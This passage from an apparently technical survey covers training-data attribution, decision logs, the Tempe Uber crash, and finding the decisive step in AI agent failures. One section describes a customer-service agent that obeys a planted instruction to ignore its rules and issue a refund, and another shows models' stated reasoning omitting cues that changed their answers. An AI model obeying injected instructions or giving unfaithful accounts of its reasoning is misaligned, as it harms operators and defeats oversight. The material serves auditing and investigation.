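BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model, yet it sometimes does better than influence estimates. Yu and colleagues cite two earlier benchmarks on which it beat gradient-based methods and one on which it lost to them. It did well on their own benchmark, where the same invented names appear in the questions and the right documents. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, it found the right sentences every time for reflexive pronouns but did worse than the best influence method on facts, partly because they ranked by the contrast between a correct and an incorrect sentence. Only the country differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", so BM25 favoured any sentence that mentioned France. It improved substantially when they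 ranked by the correct sentence alone.

These comparisons partly conflict because they use different criteria. A search method such as BM25 can find documents that state an answer, which helps in checking the answer, but it would return the same documents for a model that was never trained on them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that attribution should look for causes of an output, not for shared words.

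In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found a negligible correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings of training examples. They did not test which rankings were right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

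Influence estimates for a single output can also favour training examples with similar wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the single output with a direction in the network's embeddings that stands for a trait, such as "evil". They used training sets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the trait more than removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The method suits questions about a model's general tendencies better than questions about one answer.

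### Comparing two influence lists

To address an O-contrast, a user can subtract each training example's influence on one case from its influence on the other. The result estimates how removing the example would change the gap between the two scores. Here are invented figures for applicants A and B:

| Past borrower removed | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
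| P | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Q | −0.04 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| R | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |

P is at the top of both applicants' lists but contributes almost nothing to the difference between them. Q contributes the most, although it comes last on A's list. Someone who compares only the top few entries of each list could miss it, so the scores have to be subtracted before they are ranked. Sindlinger and colleagues found the same with reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, where influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training sentences.

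If Q's record contains an error, the lender can correct it. The comparison doesn't show which of Q's features mattered, but a further calculation can. Koh and Liang estimated how changing each feature of the four children's records would affect the prediction, and the feature that marked them as children had a large effect.

Nearly identical cases are harder to compare. Applicants with 0.51 and 0.49 years in the job will usually have similar gradients, so almost every influence cancels out when one applicant's influences are subtracted from the other's. The remaining difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates. If the applicants' scores are also 0.51 and 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, removing any training example that shifts one score by slightly more than 0.01 in the right direction would reverse a decision. Retraining on the same data from a different random start might also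 reverse one.

An output may also have no short list of influential training examples. The hospital model had one because only four of its 20,000 patients were children. When a network learns a pattern from thousands of ordinary cases, the pattern depends only slightly on each one, and the weight of a single example, 1/n, shrinks as the dataset grows. Estimating the effect of removing a whole group would help, but Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation gets sharply worse as more examples are removed.

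Even the right group of training examples can be hard to define. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model got about 660 facts right, out of 3,221 that had enough material in its training text. After they removed the sentences that named both things in each fact, and many that named only one, the retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. It may have inferred these from related facts, given common answers that happened to be correct, or learned them from sentences that the filter missed.

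## What decision logs record and what can be reconstructed from them

Attribution, nearest examples and influence estimates all need the input and the model that produced an output. By the time someone asks for an explanation, the operator may have replaced the model, changed the threshold or lost the exact input. A decision log records the input, model and threshold for each decision as the system runs, so that people can later compare two decisions or rerun one.

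### What a useful entry contains

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Input after preprocessing | Software may convert units, fill gaps or shorten text before the network receives the input |
| Retrieved context | A chatbot may have received different documents with the same question |
| Model and prompt versions | The operator may have changed either one between two decisions |
| Settings and random seed | Settings affect how a language model picks words, and the seed is a number that fixes its random choices |
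| Score and threshold | These show how close the decision was |
| Output | This is the result that someone may want explained |
| Human override | A member of staff may have reversed the system's output |
| Time and sequence number | These put the entries in order, and a skipped number reveals a gap |

Here are invented entries for the two loan applicants:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
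| Entry and time | 1041, June 3, 10:02 | 1042, June 3, 10:05 |
| Input | x1 = 1, x2 = 3 | x1 = 0, x2 = 0 |
| Retrieved context | None | None |
| Model version | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Random seed | Not used | Not used |
| Score and threshold | 1, threshold 0.5 | 0, threshold 0.5 |
| Output | Approved | Refused |
| Human override | No | No |

Logs for language models need more detail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version, prompt template and settings were live at the time, and which customers were getting them. Operators often release a new version to only some users at first, so two customers asking the same question on the same day may get answers from different versions.

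An AI agent's log should have an entry for each step that records the tool the agent called, the parameters it passed, what the tool returned and any work the agent handed to another agent. Where possible, the entry should also include the agent's written reasoning, such as how it divided up the goal and which plans it rejected. The same model generates that reasoning, so recording it doesn't prove that the agent chose its next step for the stated reason. Finding the step that decided the outcome takes further work.

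Existing log formats rarely cover all of this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that combined information about the model's computation, the rules applied to its result, the links between connected systems, and human oversight. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, which records the input, the result and the policy version, but not human overrides or anything about a machine-learning model. The paper proposes a new format, and its comparison used criteria that this format was designed to meet.

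Even the proposed format requires only ten fields in every entry. They include the output, the time and whether a person overrode the system, but not the input, the model version or the score. A valid entry can therefore be useless for comparing A with B. The full list is much longer but has no field for a random seed.

### Finding a pair, ruling out changes and replaying

The simplest use of a log is to find the second case for an O-contrast. If B doesn't already know that A got a loan, software can search the log for the most similar application with the opposite output. This is a nearest unlike neighbour taken from the system's real decisions instead of the training data.

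The user then checks what else differed. If A's and B's entries showed different model versions or thresholds, the difference between the applicants might have nothing to do with the result. Their entries match on everything except the input, and the loan network always gives the same score for the same input, so the cause must lie in the two features. For a T-contrast, the user looks instead for what changed between the two entries.

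To find out which change was responsible, the user can replay a logged decision, running it again with one item altered. In the earlier example of A's refusal in May and approval in June, suppose the log shows that the lender had changed both the model and the threshold. These are the four possible combinations, with invented scores for the May model:

| Model | Threshold | A's score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
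| May | 0.6 (May) | 0.4 | Refused |
| May | 0.5 (June) | 0.4 | Refused |
| June | 0.6 (May) | 1 | Approved |
| June | 0.5 (June) | 1 | Approved |

The new model reversed the decision, and the new threshold made no difference. Changing a version or a setting in this way answers a T-contrast. To answer an O-contrast, the user changes a feature instead, for example by replaying B's application with A's savings. Each such replay fills in one row of a table of hybrids.

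For some systems, the log alone is enough to reconstruct a decision. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested software that chooses between options by applying written policies. Its records list the policies, the options considered and the reasons for rejecting each one. These records contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while an ordinary log of permitted and refused requests contained the answers to two. An auditor could also work out every decision from its record alone, because the written policies determine the result. In a deep network, the parameters play the role of the policies, but the log usually gives only a version number, so nobody can replay the May decision if the lender has deleted the May model.

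### What a log leaves unexplained

A log shows what happened at each recorded point, but not why the network mapped an input to its score. Three lenders with different scoring rules would have the same entries for A and B. The first uses the smaller of the two numbers as the score, the second uses only years in the job, and the last uses months of savings divided by three. All three give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

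To tell the lenders apart, someone has to run an application that is not in the log. With no time in the job and three months of savings, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1. With one year in the job and no savings, they would be 0, 1 and 0.

For a neural network, Solozobov's proposed schema records the input and the output, but not how the network got from one to the other. Solozobov acknowledges this limit, which is called the "ML-opacity boundary" in the schema. Ojewale and colleagues similarly write that audit trails can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another.

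### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the system's data. This table condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

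| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
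| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Most of the wrong path predictions followed from rules that Uber's engineers had written, so investigators could explain them. The system ignored an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It therefore treated the woman as stationary each time her label changed, and expected her to travel along the next lane when a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label persisted.

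The labels are harder to explain. The NTSB states that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which its design did not allow for. But according to the same report, the system could predict the path of someone away from a crosswalk if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. The design rule therefore seems to explain the wrong path better than the wrong label. The timeline also doesn't show what in the sensor data led the system to label her a "vehicle" at one moment and a "bicycle" at another. To find out, someone would have to apply attribution to the classifier or rerun it on altered sensor data.

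The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. By then it could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard. The human operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a slight communication delay, the data doesn't show whether the slowdown had already begun.

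Uber later replayed the sensor data on software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the new version would have correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Among other changes, the new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks and no longer delayed braking. The replay answers a T-contrast between the two versions as a whole, but a single replay can't show which of the changes would have prevented the crash.

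Uber's system had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, so Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with that braking on. The simulation covered 20 variations in the woman's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

The NTSB relied mainly on other records to determine the probable cause. It concluded that the operator had failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the driving system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Streaming records showed that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

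### Why the same prompt can produce different text

Replay is less reliable for language models. The same prompt often produces different text when it is rerun, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

One reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post summarising work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example:

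(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small to register beside such a large number, so rounding removes it.

The lab, quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), attributes the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request, so other people's traffic can slightly change the scores for an identical prompt. Many people instead blame graphics chips, whose parallel parts can finish in an unpredictable order. According to the lab, batching has the same effect on other types of chip.

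The changes are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can put a different one ahead, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025 by running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. *The Unseen Variable*, an article about the work, reports that the runs produced 80 different texts. After the lab replaced parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

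This consistency makes the model slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) cites a 61.5% slowdown for the lab's version and reports an average of 34.35% for LMSYS's own version, which is built into SGLang, a program for running language models. The two figures come from different software, so they are only roughly comparable. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so outputs can be replayed exactly at higher temperatures, where the model picks tokens partly at random.

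Without such software, recording the seed and settings isn't enough to replay a run exactly, because the log doesn't record the order in which the server added numbers. An investigator can still run each prompt many times and count the answers. Suppose the log shows "Yes" for one prompt and "No" for a similar one. If both prompts produce a mixture of the two answers when repeated, the logged difference may have been due to chance. The repeated runs can't prove that it was, but they can show that the difference in wording isn't needed to explain it.

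### Detecting changes to the log

An operator who wants to hide the reason for a decision could edit its record. Tamper-evident logs make this easier to detect, usually with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. If someone changes A's savings in entry 1041, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in B's entry, 1042. Ojewale and colleagues built a small program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch.

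A person who controls the whole log can hide a change by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, someone outside the organisation has to hold part of the evidence. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that gives the requester a digitally signed receipt for each decision. An operator who later alters or removes the record can't easily explain why the receipt doesn't match the log.

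Signatures and hashes protect what the system recorded but don't show that it was true. Beshane's system doesn't check the model name, user identity or time that other software supplies, and it can't prove that the model ran at all. If the lender's software records version 2.3 while running version 2.2, the hash chain will still be valid.

An independent record provides a better check. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB compared Uber's data on the car's movement with data from Volvo's control modules and found them consistent. Volvo's modules did not record how Uber's system had labelled the woman, so they could not confirm that part of the timeline.

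The system also has to save each record before it returns the decision. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps can leave no record of that decision. In Beshane's test on one computer, a system that signed its records but could still lose them in a crash handled about 27,193 requests per second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When the system waited for confirmation that each record had been saved, it handled about 242 requests per second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. A loan applicant would not notice that delay, but it could be too slow for a system that handles thousands of decisions a second.

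### Missing fields, storage and privacy

Solozobov estimates that a log entry takes 200 to 500 bytes with little more than the required fields, and 5,000 to 20,000 bytes with everything included. A system that makes a million decisions a day would produce at most 0.5 gigabytes of short entries a day, or 5 to 20 gigabytes of full ones. Solozobov suggests keeping full entries only for high-stakes or unusual decisions and short ones for routine cases.

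This saves space, but O-contrasts need detailed records of both cases. B's refusal might qualify for a full entry, while A's routine approval gets only a short one. When B complains, the lender can see that it approved A but not which figures it used. The lender has to choose the level of detail before it knows which decisions people will want to compare.

A blank field is also ambiguous. If the "human override" field is blank, there may have been no override, or the software may have failed to record one. Solozobov's format therefore requires a yes or no in every entry.

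Complete logs contain a lot of personal information, and an agent's log may also include private documents or passwords that the agent passed to a tool. Solozobov recommends storing hashes of personal data instead of the data. An investigator who already has an application can check whether it matches the record, but can't replay the decision from the hash alone. Software also can't search the hashes for similar cases, because the hashes of 0.51 and 0.49 are no more alike than those of any other two numbers.

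Hashing a field on its own can prevent legitimate comparisons without keeping the data private. Beshane points out that hashes don't protect fields with few likely values. For example, someone who wants to know A's savings could hash every whole number of months from 0 to 600 and look for a match.

The operator can instead keep the full inputs in a separate, restricted store and put only a reference and a hash in the main log. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar division, and suggest recording who looks at the evidence. The operator can then delete one person's data without breaking the hash chain. But if A's data is deleted, B loses the comparison. B also loses it when the retention period ends. EU law requires that period to be at least six months for high-risk systems.

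## Finding the step that decided an outcome in an AI agent's log

An AI agent's log records the steps, such as model calls, searches and tool uses, that led to a result. Each step's output becomes part of the input to later steps. To explain the result, someone has to find which step decided it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call paid out the money, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

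Reading the log from top to bottom may not reveal the decisive step. An early mistake may be harmless because the agent corrects it later, and a step that looks ordinary may determine the outcome. If one agent makes a false claim and another repeats it, the same error appears at two steps. The decisive error can also come long before the run ends, by a median of 48 steps in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 human-annotated failed runs.

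### Naming the faulty agent and step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether language models can find the fault by reading the log. It has 184 logs of failed runs by teams of agents, 58 from a hand-built team and 126 from teams that software put together. Experts marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports how often various models agreed with the experts. These are the results for four of them, without a correct run to compare with:

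| Model | Right agent, hand-built team | Right step, hand-built team | Right agent, automated teams | Right step, automated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 3% | 60% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 7% | 57% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53% | 7% | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 60% | 14% | 37% | 33% |

The models often found the right agent but rarely the right step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculate that always naming the last step would be right 12% of the time for the hand-built team, more often than three of these four models. They report that the best published results since then are 28% for the hand-built team and 52% for the automated ones.

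Experts don't always agree on which steps in a log are faulty. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every faulty step in 289 logs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct answer therefore make models look worse than they are. But agreement can be much higher, as in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), where three annotators picked the critical error in 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for one set of tasks and 0.67 for longer programming tasks.

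Researchers can do without annotators by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, replayed a successful run exactly up to a certain step, inserted an error there and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark kept only the runs in which the error turned success into failure.

The newest results show a large gap between inserted and natural errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to rank a run's steps by the words and word fragments in them. They tested it in November 2026 on the 6,257 text-based runs from *Who&When Pro* and on 218 natural failures from another benchmark. ASCon is an earlier neural network trained on the same labels, and Qwen2.5-14B is a general language model not trained on them.

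| Method | Right agent, inserted errors | Right step, inserted errors | Right step, natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 41% | 31% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59% | 62% | 24% |
| ASCon | 70% | 77% | 19% |
| RecordRoute | 85% | 89% | 27% |

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason why inserted errors are easier to locate. They studied 311 *Who&When Pro* runs of an agent that plays text games. A basic classifier that read each step of the agent's reasoning in isolation found the error in all 311, evidently from the wording of the faulty step. Three general models that read whole logs, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, found it in only 56% to 59%.

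Another clue to the faulty step in these logs was that the recorded reasoning stopped there in 310 of the 311 runs, a side effect of how the benchmark's builders had inserted the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the logs scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the logs contained further reasoning after the error. RecordRoute also scores each step separately by its words, so similar clues may account for part of its 89%. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent systems not in its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, about the same as always naming the last step (49.4%).

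RecordRoute can still narrow the search. On 126 natural failures from Who&When, its first choice matched the expert's answer 37% of the time, and its top three choices included that answer 78% of the time.

Some failures may have no decisive step of the kind these benchmarks assume. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and checked, after each action, whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal. The agent put the goal out of reach in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the others it gave up, and by convention the step where it gave up is labeled as decisive, which is usually near the end. On three sets of such runs, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance when they counted only failures with a confirmed decisive step.

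### Rerunning from a changed step

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that you can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it by reading a finished log. The alternative is to change one step, let the agent continue from there and compare the outcomes.

*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for several small corrections to a step, then reruns all the later steps with each correction. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. More than one step can pass this test, since a good correction late in a run may make up for an earlier mistake.

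Shah's method doesn't need a correction. It keeps the earlier steps as they were, has the same model make one step's decision again, and lets the run continue. Because the model's choices are partly random, it does this many times:

effect of a step = average outcome when the agent redoes it − outcome in the logged run

In the refund example, let the outcome be 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent pays in 40% of the reruns of its refund decision, the effect of that step is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. If rerunning the tool call always leads to payment, because the decision is already in the agent's context, the effect of the call is 0.

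Redoing the order lookup also means redoing the refund decision that follows, so the lookup also gets an effect of −0.6, even if it made no difference itself. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, called the point of commitment. Here that is the refund decision, the last step where deciding again could still have prevented the payment.

Redoing one step at a time is also misleading when steps matter only together. If a failure requires errors at two steps, correcting either one prevents it, so each appears fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, with steps in place of features. In a simulation where two of three steps had to go wrong, those two had Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step had a value of about 0. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on simulations like this, where the right answer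 was known.

Rerunning can also address an O-contrast between two runs. Suppose a second customer with a similar order sends the same message without the planted instruction, and the agent refuses a refund. An investigator can put the second customer's message into the first run and let the agent continue. If the refunds stop, the instruction made the difference. The investigator can swap the results of the order lookups in the same way. This is a table of hybrids for logs, except that after each swap the agent has to redo all the later steps many times.

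These comparisons are reliable only if the rerun starts from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using tools that failed at random and a fixed sequence of actions, without a language model. They saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original. An investigator should therefore first rerun the log with nothing changed.

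Rerunning an agent is also harder when its tools act on the world. Rerunning the refund example with the real tool could pay the customer again, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

### A four-step chain

The result of a rerun also depends on whether later steps get new random draws or keep the original ones. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this with a constructed chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1:

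1. An inert step that affects nothing, with 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. A search, with 0 and 1 equally likely.
3. Another inert step, with 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. A tool call that copies the search result 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time.

The outcome is 0.5 × search + 0.5 × tool call. In the logged run, the search produced 1 and the tool call copied that value, so the outcome was 1. The search is the decisive step because it affects the outcome both directly and through the tool call.

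Suppose first that every later step gets fresh randomness. Redoing step 1 then also reruns the search, which produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average outcome is therefore 0.5, and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Redoing only the search gives the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so you can't tell from their size which step mattered.

Now suppose that later steps keep their original random draws. If step 1 is redone, the search still produces 1 and the tool call copies it, so the outcome stays 1 and the effect is 0. If the search is redone instead, it produces 0 or 1 and the tool call copies the new result, so the outcome averages 0.5 and the effect is −0.5.

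| Step | Effect with fresh randomness | Effect with original randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inert | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Search | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. Inert | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The effects of −0.05 arise because the search result stays at 1 while there is another chance that the tool call will reverse it, which makes the average outcome 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Keeping the original randomness seems to solve the problem, but it fails on about one run in ten. On those runs, the tool call originally reversed the search result, so it does so again in every rerun. If the search produces s, the outcome is

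0.5 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s) = 0.5

The outcome is 0.5 whatever the search finds, so the search has an effect of exactly 0, the same as the inert steps, even though it is the decisive step. But if the tool call's result is held fixed, redoing the search changes the average outcome by 0.25. The two routes from the search to the outcome cancel exactly only because they have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros with the other weights tested. Still, a zero from a single run doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

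Two reasonable rules can also select different steps. In all 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule chose the tool call, but in 52 of them the search had the largest effect with the original randomness. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the outcome became inevitable at the tool call, while the search was the step whose own result made the difference.

Keeping the original randomness is harder with a language model. When a changed step alters the text, the model's probabilities for the next token also change, so the same random number may select a different token. In simulations where the original and changed probabilities differed by 18%, reusing the random number selected the same token 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time with 100,000. A method that uses both sets of probabilities selected the same token 82% of the time at either size. Mahale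 did not test this on an actual language model.

The chain also does not show how often these problems occur in real agents. Mahale published a plan for an experiment to compare the steps that monitoring tools highlight, such as those that took longest or produced the most text, with the steps that reruns identify as important. Mahale did not run the experiment because no suitable live system was available.

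### The agent's own written reasoning

Many logs include the agent's stated reasons for its next action. Reading these reasons takes much less work than rerunning the agent, but they may leave out what changed the result. A researcher can check this by running a model with and without some cue. If the answer changes and the stated reasons don't mention the cue, the reasons have left out something that affected the answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which language models failed to acknowledge cues that had demonstrably affected their answers.

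Javadov and colleagues tested the stated reasons of ten models that accept both text and images. In one task, the models chose a film's genres from its plot summary and poster, then stated which genres they would have chosen from each alone. The researchers compared these statements with the models' actual choices when given only the summary or only the poster. In 48.8% of cases, the statements implied that the summary alone would have led to the same answer and the poster alone would not, but this was true in only 25.5% of cases. The statements implied that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, compared with an actual figure of 38%.

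The models were also poor at predicting how information they had not seen would affect their answers. Given only one of the two inputs, they predicted what they would answer with both. The typical predicted rate of change was below 10% on all four tasks in the study. On the film task, a typical model changed its answer in 70.1% of cases when it received the missing input. Models changed their answers more often than they had predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

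Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which told the models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that hint for two of the models, the typical predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Actual changes still outnumbered predicted ones in most tests with alternative wordings.

The film results obtained after the models had seen both inputs are more relevant to logs, because they concern reasons for an answer the model has already given. They are still only indirect evidence about agents, because the models were answering set questions about their inputs, mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off, whereas an agent often writes its reasoning before it acts. However, Javadov and colleagues found similar results when they switched reasoning on for two models.

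Incomplete reasons can still be useful evidence. Models in this study rarely said that their input was not enough, but when they did, they were often right. Such a warning in a log therefore deserves attention, but its absence is little evidence that the input was enough. Javadov and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which models' explanations helped predict the models' behaviour on related inputs.

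Recorded reasoning can also help locate errors. When Xu and Gao removed it from the text-game logs, the share of faulty steps that the three general models found fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. This drop may overstate the reasoning's value for natural failures, because the inserted errors were often visible in the reasoning.

The reasoning also becomes part of the input to later steps, so it can influence what the agent does next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment on mathematics and logic problems in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

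An investigator can test a stated reason by rerunning the agent. Suppose the agent refunded one customer but refused another with a similar order, and it logged damage on arrival as the reason for the refund. The investigator can add the same damage report to the second customer's case and run it several times. If the agent still refuses, the damage alone doesn't explain the difference.

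## What people can do with these explanations

An accurate explanation is only useful if people can do something with it. Studies of users set four main tasks:

| Task | Question for the participant | Example with a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What will the model do with this input? | Will the model approve this applicant? |
| Spot an error | Is this output wrong? | Did the model misjudge this applicant? |
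| Find a hidden bias | Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | Does the model use gender? |
| Make a decision | What is the right answer? | Will this applicant repay the loan? |

Doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at another. A loan officer could learn to predict a model's refusals without noticing which of them are mistakes. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) therefore separately measures how well people forecast bicycle demand with a model's help, how well they understand the model, and whether they can tell where it makes large errors.

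Prediction is the closest of the four to an O-contrast. Someone who knows why A got a loan and B didn't should be able to say which changes to B's application would get it approved.

### Why ratings are not enough

In many studies, people give their opinion of an explanation instead of doing a task. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students viewed 60 pairs of images and saliency maps and rated how far they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that it made them trust the classification. These ratings can't show whether the students understood the decision. Higher trust isn't always good, because some classifications are wrong.

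*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reports that saliency maps often increased people's stated trust in a model without improving their performance with it. Researchers can rank two methods differently depending on whether they measure ratings or performance.

### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, leaving out any that collected only ratings. Of the 47 that compared people who had maps with people who had none, 26 (55%) found a benefit, 33 (70%) found no effect and 14 (30%) found harm. The figures overlap because one study can find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only 53% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

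The results depended heavily on the task. Maps helped most consistently with finding a hidden bias. For example, people who saw them were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, although they didn't reject it completely. There was little convincing evidence that maps help people classify images themselves, whether of everyday objects or medical conditions. One exception was that people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test.

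In three experiments in Müller's review, people tried to predict a classifier's output, with different results. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it had learned to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when the classifier kept confusing two similar species of fox, probably because the maps looked almost the same whether it was right or wrong. The same problem is likely when near-identical inputs produce different outputs.

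Maps usually helped people judge the model more when its output was wrong than when it was right, but they helped people classify the image only when the model was right. In one study, maps helped people recognise a model that relied on a misleading clue, such as the background, but not models that had learned from wrong labels or had lost some of their training. Participants mostly ignored the maps and looked at the labels.

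The most common harm was that people agreed with the model when it was wrong. A clear, well-placed attribution map doesn't prevent this, and can make people agree whether or not the model is right.

### Saliency maps compared with nearest examples

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study in which 320 lay people judged whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. One experiment used ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied categories, and the other used 120 breeds of dog. Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence in that label. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three training images from the predicted class whose embeddings were closest to the photograph's.

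One of the maps was a control, made by a program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using any information from the classifier.

The test images were one-third correctly labelled photographs, one-third ordinary mistakes and one-third adversarial examples, all of which had wrong labels. The table shows the average share of correct judgements:

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
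|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
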